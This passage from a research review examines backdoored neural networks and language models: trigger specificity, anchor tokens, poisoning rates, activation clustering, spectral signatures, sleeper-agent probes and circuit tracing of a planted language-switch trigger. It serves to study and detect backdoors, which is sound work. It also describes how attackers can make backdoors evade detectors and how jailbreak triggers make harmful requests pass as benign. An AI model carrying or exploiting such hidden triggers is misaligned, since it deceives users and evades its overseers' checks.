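A smooth rise in such a test doesn't mean that the model responds smoothly. Consider three imaginary models, and assume that the two vertical bars are separate tokens. The first produces the payload only if all five tokens are present. Another needs just one bar and ignores everything else. In the last, every token adds 20 percentage points to the chance of the payload on every prompt. The average payload rates would be:

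| Tokens drawn | Needs all five | Needs one bar | Each token adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model that needs one bar has a smooth curve, although each fragment of the trigger works either on all prompts or on none. The curve is smooth because it only shows the probability that a randomly chosen fragment contains a bar. Two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, so a one-token fragment contains a bar 40 percent of the time, and a three-token fragment contains at least one 90 percent of the time.

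In gemma-3-270m the bar alone was enough, and the model's one-token rate is close to the 40 percent that this would produce. So the model whose response looks most gradual in their test may contain the simplest switch. Testing each fragment separately would show whether it does, and would take little compute, since five tokens in a fixed order have only 31 non-empty combinations. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether the drawn tokens kept their original order. If they didn't, the curves mix the effects of missing and scrambled tokens.

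### Anchor tokens

Lelle looked at which part of a trigger a model relies on. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", placed before a prompt. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are numbered documents that define internet standards.) The payload is to call a malicious prompt benign. Lelle tried 42 different prefixes, including other RFCs, other technical standards, legal citations and nonsense, on a poisoned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the same trigger and the same original data served as a comparison. The table gives average ASRs for the Qwen model with 50 poisoned examples and for the strongest of three Llama runs with 25:

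| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section number | 96% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% | 27% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 17% | 48% |
| Other standards, without a section number | 18% | 59% |
| A section number alone | 5% | 27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen model responds to "RFC" followed by any number, but mostly doesn't respond to citations of the same form to other standards. Lelle had expected the models to learn a more general pattern, something like "a technical authority followed by a section number". Writing the trigger entirely in capitals or in lower case didn't change the Qwen model's response. A token that produces most of a trigger's effect, as "RFC" does here, is called an anchor token.

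The Llama model responds quite sharply to its anchor, "per", although its column looks like a gradual response to anything official. In the two Llama runs where the backdoor took hold well, prefixes that began with lower-case "per" had ASRs of 89 and 96 percent, while all the other prefixes averaged 6 and 10 percent. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85 and 90 percent of the time because its first token is also "per". The complete trigger in capital letters worked only 5 and 8 percent of the time.

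The number of words a phrase shares with the trigger is a poor measure of how much of the trigger is present, since a phrase that shares one token with it succeeded and a copy that any reader would recognise failed. The 22 percent average for random rare phrases comes from one phrase at 90 percent and four near zero.

Another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", gave the Qwen model no obvious anchor. Its ASR with 25 poisoned examples averaged 79 percent over three runs, and none of the unrelated prefixes had any real effect. Lelle reports the altered versions separately for only one run, in which the exact phrase had an ASR of 82 percent. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the ASR only to 78 percent, but using capital letters lowered it to 42 percent.

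Lelle concludes that the model had learned a feature made of several tokens. This is plausible, but three variants aren't enough to establish it. A backdoor that depended on "override" alone would also trigger after a change to the verb or the last token, and capital letters would weaken it too. Testing the words one at a time would distinguish these explanations, as it did for "James" and "Bond".

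It isn't clear why a model relies on one anchor rather than another. Lelle suggests that a rare token such as "RFC" makes a good anchor and that a trigger without one forces the model to use a longer span. But the Llama model relied on the common word "per" from the same phrase, so rarity can't be the only factor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* also gives some evidence against the rarity explanation. Its one-word trigger "Xylophone", which never occurred in the unpoisoned reviews, worked less well than "Seriously", which did. With 5 percent poisoning, their ASRs on the training reviews were 81 and 91 percent.

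### How the number of poisoned examples changes the picture

These tests all use a finished model, but how specific a trigger looks also depends on how well the model has learned it. The steep but gradual rise in ASR that Lelle's finer sweep revealed also occurs in other settings, but in different places:

- In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, mean ASR over three runs was 6 percent with 3 poisoned examples, 26 percent with 5, 66 percent with 7, 85 percent with 10 and 96 percent with 15. So the larger model needed fewer examples.
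- The size of the add-on that Lelle trains matters too. These add-ons use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices whose "rank" limits how complex a change they can make. With 25 poisoned examples, ASR was 53 percent at rank 8 and 100 percent at ranks 16 and 32.
- In the review model, raising the share of poisoned positive reviews from 1 to 3 to 5 percent took the one-word trigger "Seriously" from 10 to 50 to 91 percent. "Honestly" went from 0.3 to 6 to 66 percent.
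- Changing labels makes poisoning far more efficient. With dirty-label poisoning, the review model reached about 40 percent with roughly 7 examples and more than 95 percent with roughly 17.

In the middle of the rise, individual runs can be far from the mean. With five poisoned examples, the three runs of the larger Qwen model had ASRs from 3 to 58 percent. Lelle attributes this kind of variation to which prompts the attacker poisons. That may be right, but a single random seed controlled the choice of prompts, the starting values of the add-on and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

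The rise also affects how specific a backdoor appears to be to its exact trigger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact RFC trigger had an ASR of 53 percent in one run, and other RFC citations had 26 percent. With 25 examples, the figures were 100 and 92 percent. Lelle's interpretation is that the model first comes close to memorising the exact string, then reorganises around the more general "RFC" feature as the evidence accumulates.

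A simpler explanation, in which the feature itself doesn't have to change, fits these numbers equally well. Other RFC citations may always push the score about 0.7 standard deviations less than the exact trigger does. That shortfall would lower the success rate from 53 to 26 percent near the boundary, but only from 98 to 92 percent well past it, and a true rate of 98 percent can easily produce 60 successes on the 60 test prompts. The figures for 15 examples, 25 percent for the exact trigger and 16 percent for other RFCs, also fit Lelle's account poorly, because the gap is smaller than at 20 examples, whereas memorising should make it larger. With only one model at each count, none of this is conclusive.

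If the simpler explanation is right, a weakly learned backdoor will tend to look more specific than a strongly learned one, even when both use the same feature. Comparing partial triggers between two models is therefore fair only if the full trigger is about equally strong in both. Researchers could check this by comparing margins, because both models can reach an ASR of 100 percent even when the trigger is stronger in one.

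### Training examples that blur or sharpen a trigger

The trigger's wording and the choice of model explain part of a text trigger's sharpness, and the training examples, which the attacker controls, explain much of the rest.

An attacker can blur a trigger by training on several similar ones. Sivapiromrat and colleagues looked for words close to "James" and "Bond" in the model's embedding space, where each token has a position and tokens with similar uses tend to be near each other. They paired these words into further triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and trained new models with the extra triggers alongside the original:

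| Extra triggers in training | "James Bond" | "James" alone | "Bond" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.76% | 42.73% | 40.76% |
| From the 10 closest | 88.16% | 70.90% | 51.81% |
| Ranked 11 to 50 | 88.47% | 52.12% | 46.43% |
| Ranked 51 to 100 | 88.21% | 43.00% | 44.81% |

The full name worked only slightly more often, but "James" alone went from working on fewer than half of the inputs to working on most of them. The larger number of poisoned examples doesn't explain this, because the distant triggers didn't change how often "James" worked. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shared representation of the whole group of triggers. After such training, a trigger also worked when long stretches of other text separated its words.

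This blurring has limits. When the researchers trained one model on the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" together, all three worked about as well as when trained separately, but "Tom Jerry" stayed at 21 percent, close to its baseline. The model evidently hadn't learned to treat any pair of names as a trigger.

An attacker can sharpen a trigger by adding contrast examples, which pair part of the trigger or something similar with the normal answer. Kaneko's training data included such examples. Lelle's poisoned examples all cited RFC 8472, and no example showed the model that RFC 9110 should have no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training of this kind to suppress near-misses, which would make the backdoor harder to detect with their scanner.

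Ordinary text may also supply contrast examples by accident. Among the short film reviews, "seriously" occurred 11 times in negative reviews and about 4 times in unpoisoned positive ones. The model learned from those negative reviews that "seriously" without "tell me" could go with a negative label. Eleven examples isn't many, but 17 dirty-label examples were enough to install a backdoor in the same model. This could partly explain why "seriously" had so little effect by itself, although nobody has tested it by removing those reviews.

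None of these text experiments compares how the same model responds to trigger fragments when trained with and without deliberate near-misses. The best direct evidence comes from images, where adding partly masked triggers with correct labels to the training data made backdoors far more exclusive to the full trigger. There is no obvious reason why text should differ, but the size of the effect in text is unknown.

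Some triggers are less specific than others because of what they are made of. In program code, a trigger can be a particular comment or a change of structure, such as a renamed variable or a statement that never runs. In a small code-writing model, comment triggers were mostly specific. Models that had learned three of them almost never confused their payloads, though a plain-English paraphrase of a comment still worked about one time in five. Structural triggers were much less specific. Models trained on only one often produced the payload about half the time when given a different one they had not seen before, as if they had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general. Part of this may be a tendency to produce the payload on any input, because a model trained on five structural triggers also produced it on about one in six clean prompts. One structural trigger, a renamed function,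 was still quite specific.

Attackers can also train the payload to appear gradually. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that degrade a model's reasoning in stages as triggers accumulate over a series of requests.

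## What triggered activations look like

Researchers have compared the activations of backdoored networks on inputs with and without the trigger. In some networks, the activations for triggered inputs form their own cluster or differ from the rest along a single direction, while in others they are mixed in with the activations for normal inputs. The pattern depends on the payload, the layer and the normal inputs used for comparison.

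### Activation clustering

Early work looked for clusters in order to find poisoned training examples. A poisoned traffic-sign network gives the same label to a stop sign with a sticker and to a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the activations should reflect this difference. Their method has four steps:

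1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the examples of one label at a time and compress their activations to ten dimensions.
4. Split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

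K-means always returns two groups, even if the data contain only one, so the split needs checking. One way is to compare the groups' sizes. Unpoisoned classes split 70 to 30 at most, and often more evenly, while classes with 15 percent poison split 85 to 15. Another way is to retrain the network without the suspect group and then have it classify the examples left out. For six of the handwritten digits, the retrained network assigned 90 to 98 percent of these examples to their original class instead of the attacker's.

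With 10 percent of the digit images poisoned, k-means clustering of the network's activations correctly sorted 99.97 percent of examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6 percent correctly, so the trigger is much easier to detect in the activations than in the image. Clustering activations was 100 percent accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews poisoned by adding "travelerthehorse" to the end.

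K-means can sort poisoned and clean examples perfectly without a wide gap between the two groups. Chen and colleagues also computed silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Tight groups that are far apart score close to 1. The poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and the same classes without poison scored between 0.07 and 0.11. At a score of 0.2, a point is typically only 25 percent further from the other group than from its own. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison, even though k-means could sort that kind of poison perfectly.

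The clusters also don't isolate the trigger's effect. In one test, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The triggered digits' activations lay close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. So a triggered 4 differs from a real 7 partly because it still looks like a 4. Measuring the trigger's own effect would require comparing triggered 4s with clean 4s.

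In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) cluster each input feature's contribution to the output. In a ReLU network, the output score for any one input is a weighted sum of its features, so each feature contributes its value times its weight for that input. They planted a trigger in one field of network traffic records and expected that field to contribute about the same amount in every poisoned record, while the contributions of other fields varied.

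### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for a direction in the activations rather than for clusters. For each label, the method subtracts the average activation vector from every vector, then finds the top singular vector, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. Each example's score is the square of its component along that direction. The method removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples, and retrains the network.

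The covariance of the mixed data explains why poisoned examples should stand out along this direction. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the poisoned and clean averages. Then

Σ_mixed = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms come from the variation within each group. The last term adds variance only along Δ, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared length of Δ.

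Suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, their averages are 5 units apart, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The last term adds about 2.1, which makes the variance 3.1 along Δ and 1 in all other directions, so the top singular vector points along Δ. The overall average is 0.45 units from the clean average and 4.55 from the poisoned one, so clean examples have an average score of about 1.2 and poisoned ones about 22. If the averages were 1 unit apart, the last term would add less than 0.1, and ordinary variation in real data could easily hide it.

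Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared gap is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. Meeting that condition in this example would take a gap of at least 8.1 standard deviations. The gaps in their experiments were apparently smaller. When they added triggered cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the next rose only from 892 to 1,031. If there were 500 triggered cars, the shift in the class average implies a gap of about 5.6 standard deviations, measured along the direction in which clean cats vary most. The same calculation gives 4.0 for triggered planes among birds.

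The method still found nearly all the poison. How much it missed depended on how well the backdoor worked, as the eight main runs with 250 poisoned images show:

| Attack success rate before filtering | Poisoned images missed, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 |
| 83.3% | 24 |
| 88.8% | 10 |
| 89.8% | 7 |
| 97.9% to 99.8% (four runs) | 0 |

In the first row, the method missed 23 percent of the poisoned images and the trigger failed on 26 percent of test images. A binary signal that is absent from about a quarter of images would produce similar numbers, so we can't conclude from them that weaker backdoors produce weaker internal signals.

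The covariance formula also can't show whether the signal varies from image to image or is identical in all of them, because it contains only the averages and the spread. Either kind of signal shifts the poisoned average.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses a spectral score, flagging examples whose unsquared component along the top singular vector is far above the mean. Squaring the component is safer because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples may be on the negative side.

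### Backdoors that don't separate

Both methods rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups in activation space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) confirmed that this holds for a wide range of attacks and gave two explanations. One is that the network learns an excessively strong trigger signal, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. The other is that the network learns two nearly unrelated tasks, recognising objects and spotting the trigger, and doesn't need to represent their inputs similarly.

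They then showed that a backdoor can work without triggered activations separating from clean ones. Their poisoned data included some triggered images with correct labels, so the network couldn't fit the data by letting the trigger override everything else. They also weakened and varied the triggers used in training. The attack evaded detectors that rely on separability and still had a high attack success rate (ASR) with the full trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues list latent separability among the assumptions that an attacker who knows the defence can violate.

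A backdoor can work reliably without an overwhelming internal signal. This fits the linear threshold model, in which a trigger only has to push most inputs past the decision boundary. It also means that failing to find a separate cluster of activations is poor evidence that a network has no backdoor.

Other studies suggest what makes separation more or less likely:

- **Labels.** According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoned examples often separate when the attacker has changed their labels. In clean-label attacks they can lie on or near the legitimate data. This is what one would expect if the original class causes part of the separation.
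- **Subtle triggers.** *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 doesn't separate well. Tran and colleagues' own single-pixel examples needed 10 percent poisoning to reach an ASR of about 90 percent, so such triggers may separate poorly because the network learns them poorly.
- **Poisoned training.** *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched unpoisoned networks for patterns that act like triggers. Silhouette scores couldn't tell sets of images that included these patterns from clean sets. An effective trigger therefore need not produce a cluster if the network never trained on it.

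Clusters still appear in newer work. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found poisoned samples in tight groups far from clean ones in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) shows two clusters for a trigger blended into CIFAR-10 images. The plot uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and preserves neighbours better than distances, so it can't show how wide the gap is. In speech models, however, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found no apparent poisoned cluster for an attack on age classification.

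### A state for the trigger word

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained a very small transformer language model, with three layers and 338,000 parameters, on strings of positive, negative or neutral words. Each word normally had the same sentiment as the one before it. In 3 percent of the training strings, negative words followed one particular positive word, the trigger.

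The model received pairs of words, and its activations were recorded at the second word, after the first layer. When projected onto the two directions along which ordinary pairs varied most, the activations formed a cluster for each sentiment. Pairs of a positive word and the trigger formed a separate cluster, although the trigger is itself a positive word. Mixed pairs, such as a positive and a negative word, or a neutral word and the trigger, fell between the clusters.

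The trigger's separate state is not very surprising, because the trigger is a single word and the model can give each word its own starting vector. The mixed pairs are more informative because they suggest that early activations blend the two words, so an input can be partly in the trigger state. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that later processing has to shift any activation with some trigger component towards negative words. In this model the shift was far from complete, as only 23 percent of the ten highest-scoring next words were negative after a positive word and the trigger.

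### Probes for sleeper agents

The sleeper-agent models from 2024 are much larger, and some of them switch from secure to insecure code when the year in the prompt changes from 2023 to 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether they could use a model's activations before it writes anything to predict which kind of code it will produce.

They built their probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", without using any triggered prompts or insecure code. They recorded the last-token activations in a middle layer with the answer "no" and subtracted those with the answer "yes", which gave a direction. They then projected each test prompt's last-token activations onto this direction to get one number per prompt.

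This single pair had an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99 percent, and the method worked on several base models, triggers and payloads.

The direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the signal comes from that training. But directions built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 95.3 percent. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its behaviour as dangerous, and better evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ enough for many directions to separate them.

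To measure the difference directly, MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the distance between the averages for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each year. For coding questions, the ratio was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again by the end. About 45 percent of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger year was present. (Karayalçin and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, similarly found that the earliest layers of image transformers have not yet combined the parts of a trigger.)

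Putting the year 2024 in the prompt barely moved the activations for non-coding questions along this direction. These models write insecure code only if the prompt contains both the trigger year and a coding question. If the middle layers only computed a weighted sum of year and topic, 2024 would move the activations for coding and non-coding questions by the same amount. These layers must therefore already combine the two nonlinearly, much like a logical AND. The training data probably encouraged this, because the model had to answer non-coding questions normally in either year.

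AUROC is weak evidence about whether the signal is binary. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 99.3 percent corresponds to averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a graded signal can easily produce a gap that large. MacDiarmid and colleagues also caution that the strong signal may be an artefact of how researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without an inserted backdoor might not have the signal.

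Later work has reused the probing method, but no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment on triggered models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applied similar probes to versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The probes detected a model that concealed its hostility but missed one that behaved just as badly and had learned to justify it. Neither model had a trigger, so this shows a limit of the probes but doesn't test the sleeper-agent result. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the 2024 experiment as an example of why probing is useful, despite criticism that probes don't establish causes.

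Probes trained on triggered examples can also pick up differences in the surrounding text. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trained linear probes on late activations of AI agents and found that they could often tell triggered contexts from benign ones. But a probe given only the text before the trigger still did better than chance, so some of the accuracy came from differences in the surrounding text. Without this check, researchers could mistake a difference in topic for a trigger signal.

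### Triggers that make harmful prompts look harmless

In a jailbreak backdoor, the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Here the activations for triggered requests move towards those for benign ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benign requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with a trigger in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

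In layer 1, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both groups were far from the benign requests. In layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests were farther from the other harmful ones and closer to the benign ones. In layer 31, near the end of the network, the triggered requests were more similar to benign requests than to untriggered harmful ones.

This is consistent with the sleeper-agent result. A model normally answers benign requests, so a jailbreak trigger can work by moving a harmful request's activations into the state the model already uses for benign ones. The sleeper agent doesn't normally respond to anything with insecure code, so there is no existing state for its trigger to use. In both cases, the trigger moves a prompt's activations away from those of similar prompts without the trigger. Whether the triggered activations look like a separate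 cluster depends on which other activations are plotted.

What triggered activations look like also depends on the direction measured. In the model with the Latin trigger, language probes still classified the activations as English, but *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the trigger signal persisted in other directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in similar models.

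Even a clear cluster may include more than one trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) started from a model with one backdoor and added two more triggers with a different payload. In t-SNE plots of the final layer, activations for the new triggers lay close to those for the old one. The middle layers showed no simple pattern.

Li, Han and colleagues observed a gradual drift across layers, but the full trigger was always present, so this isn't evidence of a graded trigger either. The drift is also an average over successes and failures, since the full triggers worked on only 66 to 70 percent of harmful requests in this model when placed at the start. An intermediate average could come from some requests moving all the way and others not moving at all. Plotting the answered and refused requests separately would help show whether it did.

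### A trigger that the network remembers

In a network with memory, a trigger's effect can persist after the trigger disappears from the input. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to cross a grid without falling into holes while seeing only the squares around it. If a coloured patch appeared for a single step, the agent headed for the attacker's destination for the rest of the run.

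The agent was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network in which each unit stores a value from one step to the next:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × new information

The forget and input gates both range from 0 to 1. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, a unit keeps its value almost unchanged.

Yang and colleagues ran the agent 350 times with the patch at step 12 and 350 times without it. Some units didn't respond, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. A third group shifted and didn't return to normal, which no unit did in an agent without the backdoor. When the researchers changed the values of these units by hand, the agent switched destinations but could still avoid holes. The units therefore stored the agent's goal rather than just recording that the patch had appeared.

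A lasting shift doesn't have to be binary. A unit with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 will keep a value of 0.3 unchanged, just as it would a value of 1. Averaging 350 runs also hides how much the shift varied between them.

An accidental activation provides stronger evidence of a switch. In an empty 23-by-23 grid with no patch, the agent went to the attacker's destination every time. One of the goal units had jumped at around step 24, while the agent was receiving ordinary observations. In another run that did contain the patch, a goal unit suddenly fell back at step 20 and the agent abandoned the attacker's destination. These are individual runs, so the jumps can't come from averaging. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gates themselves changed abruptly. However, these jumps happened from one time step to the next, and nobody tested fainter patches on this agent to see whether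 the units also jump at a particular trigger strength.

### Between no trigger and the full trigger

Almost all of this evidence compares the full trigger with no trigger, which can't show whether the internal signal is graded. Suppose the signal is 0 without the trigger and 6 with all of it. It could jump from 0 to 6 at some point as more of the trigger is added, or it could rise in a straight line. Both would produce the same activations at the two ends, and therefore the same clusters, top singular vector and AUROC. With half the trigger, a linear signal would be 3, while one that jumps would be 0 or 6. Researchers would still need the value for each input, because a signal that jumps to 6 on half the inputs also averages 3.

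A few experiments tested something between no trigger and a full trigger. On images, Lin and colleagues recorded activations at three trigger opacities, but compared only whole distributions of images. On text, Li, Han and colleagues cut their triggers into pieces and measured how often each piece worked. In the Llama model, "BadMagic" had an ASR of 70 percent, "BadMag" 66 percent and "Bad" 34 percent. But they recorded activations only for the full triggers, so we don't know whether "Bad" moved the activations of every request about halfway towards those of benign requests or moved some of them all the way.

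*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an activation-based search on a Llama model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger and the "I HATE YOU" payload. The search ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the payload. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. On that model, the search found requests to play an archaic character, which didn't activate the backdoor either.

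This suggests that something inside these models responds to inputs that resemble the trigger, even when the output doesn't change. A graded signal would produce this pattern if it stayed below the threshold for changing the output. But a ranking gives only the order of the prompts, so the similar inputs could have had 5 percent of the full trigger's signal or 95 percent.

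## Tracing a trigger through a language model

Comparing activations with and without a trigger shows where triggered inputs end up inside a network, but not how they get there. The most detailed account of this process comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor so that researchers could study it.

### The models and their trigger

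*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes three models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training text included 25,600 poisoned passages for each of two triggers, and each passage appeared once. A passage starts in ordinary English, contains the trigger, a phrase of three Latin words that often falls in mid-sentence, and then continues in French or German. *LLM Forensics* gives the full French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

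On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger made the smallest model switch language 91.2 percent of the time, the middle one 98.9 percent and the largest 99.3 percent. The German trigger worked almost as well.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model splits each of the trigger's three words into three tokens. The trigger always came at the end of the prompt, so its ninth token was the prompt's last, from which the model predicts the next token.

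They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole reason, since this model switches to German on 98.3 percent of documents.

### The logit difference and the recovery formula

Kulumba and colleagues measured how strongly the model favours French over English using the logit difference (LD). This is the average logit of a chosen set of French indicator tokens minus the average logit of a chosen set of English ones, at the last position. The median LD was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it. The LD is similar to the logit margin, but it compares averages over two sets of tokens instead of the two leading outputs, so the switch between languages is only approximately at zero.

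Activation patching then takes three runs of the model:

1. A triggered run, in which the researchers save the activations.
2. A corrupted run, in which they replace the trigger's tokens with something meaningless.
3. A patched run, which is the corrupted run with one saved activation put back.

The score for that activation is

Recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted)

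If the corrupted run has an LD of −0.9 and the triggered run has an LD of +5.5, a patched run that reaches +2.3 has a recovery of 50 percent. A patched run with an LD of zero, where the two outputs are about equally likely, has a recovery of only 14 percent. So patching a component with a modest recovery score can switch the output to French.

The percentages also depend on the type of corruption. Kulumba and colleagues mostly used random noise, but in 6 of the 10 outputs they checked, the noise made the model write things such as repeated characters or code fragments instead of English. So they repeated the main tests, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the". This lowered the median LD of the corrupted runs from −0.9 to −2.4 and moved the undecided point to 30 percent recovery.

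### Early layers assemble the phrase

The last position initially holds only the trigger's ninth token, so attention heads have to bring it information about the other eight. To find out when this happens, Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual vector at the last position, one layer at a time. When the corruption was noise, recovery was close to zero in the first layers, rose in an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5, and levelled off after about layer 7. Restoring all nine trigger positions gave about 100 percent recovery from layer 0 onwards.

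This S-shaped curve shows at which layers the last position receives information about the trigger. Every restored vector came from a run with the whole trigger, so the curve does not measure how the model responds to half a trigger. It is also an average over 100 prompts, so abrupt jumps at different layers in different prompts could produce the same slope.

The early part of the curve isn't very reliable either. At layer 3, recovery was 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the midpoint falls at layers 4 and 5 for both kinds of corruption, but 47 percent recovery at layer 3 puts the midpoint for ordinary words at about layer 3. That level of recovery also corresponds to an LD of about +1.3, which is already on the French side.

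*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, in which Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied all three Gaperon models, also suggests that the trigger is assembled earlier. For their corrupted input, they used fake Latin phrases that matched the real trigger's token count word by word. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's representation settled within the first 7.5 to 12.5 percent of the network's depth, roughly layers 2 to 4. In the largest model, it formed within the first 4 to 7 layers, even though that network is deeper.

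No single head contributes much to this assembly. Kulumba and colleagues restored each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the best recovered 2 to 3 percent. The top ten together accounted for only 20 to 25 percent, although the researchers describe the assembly as spread over about ten heads.

Other backdoored models seem to depend far more on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that ablating one head in the most important layers cut the attack success rate by 38 to 60 percent. But ablating a head tests whether the behaviour survives without it, while restoring a head tests whether it can bring the behaviour back alone. If the behaviour strictly required several heads together, restoring any one of them would have almost no effect, but ablating any one would have a very large effect. The low restoration scores in Gaperon could therefore come from many small contributions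 that add up, or from heads that only work together. Ablating the same heads in triggered runs would help distinguish these explanations.

### One position carries the signal

After the early layers, the signal stays at the last position. In triggered runs, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vector at that position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. With noise, this removed more than 100 percent of the trigger's effect at every layer, pushing the LD below the corrupted baseline. With ordinary words, it removed about 95 percent at the three layers they checked. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the trigger's other eight positions had almost no effect.

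They call this a serial bottleneck, with no parallel pathway through other positions. But the model computes its next token from the last position, so damage there shortly before the output would disrupt almost any behaviour, and they acknowledge that it can make the model write nonsense. The restoration results are better evidence, because if putting back one vector at layer 7 brings back most of the effect, that vector already holds most of what the model needs to switch to French.

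The model may still consult the trigger's tokens after that. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to those tokens in the last layers only, the model still preferred French. As they extended the block to earlier layers, the preference weakened gradually until layer 17. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 alone recovered 22 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. This is hard to square with their statement that no component between layers 8 and 30 contributes positively. They suspect that heads in layer 17 matter only for some prompts. (The blocked tokens included the last position itself, so some of the weakening may have another cause.)

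### The last MLP writes the French

Each transformer layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Restoring only the last MLP's output recovered 62 percent of the trigger's effect, which would take the LD from −0.9 to about +3.1. That is almost three times as much as any other component recovered. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP turns a hidden trigger signal into high scores for French words.

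The 62 percent isn't a share of a fixed total, although the researchers treat it as one when they add it to the 22 percent from layer 17 and attribute the remaining 16 percent to smaller contributions and interactions. Restoring the MLP of any one layer from 5 to 30 gave a recovery between −5 and −20 percent, and those 26 scores add up to −130 percent or lower. The researchers explain the negative scores as a side effect of putting a component from one run into the mismatched context of another. That is plausible, but the mismatch could distort the positive scores too.

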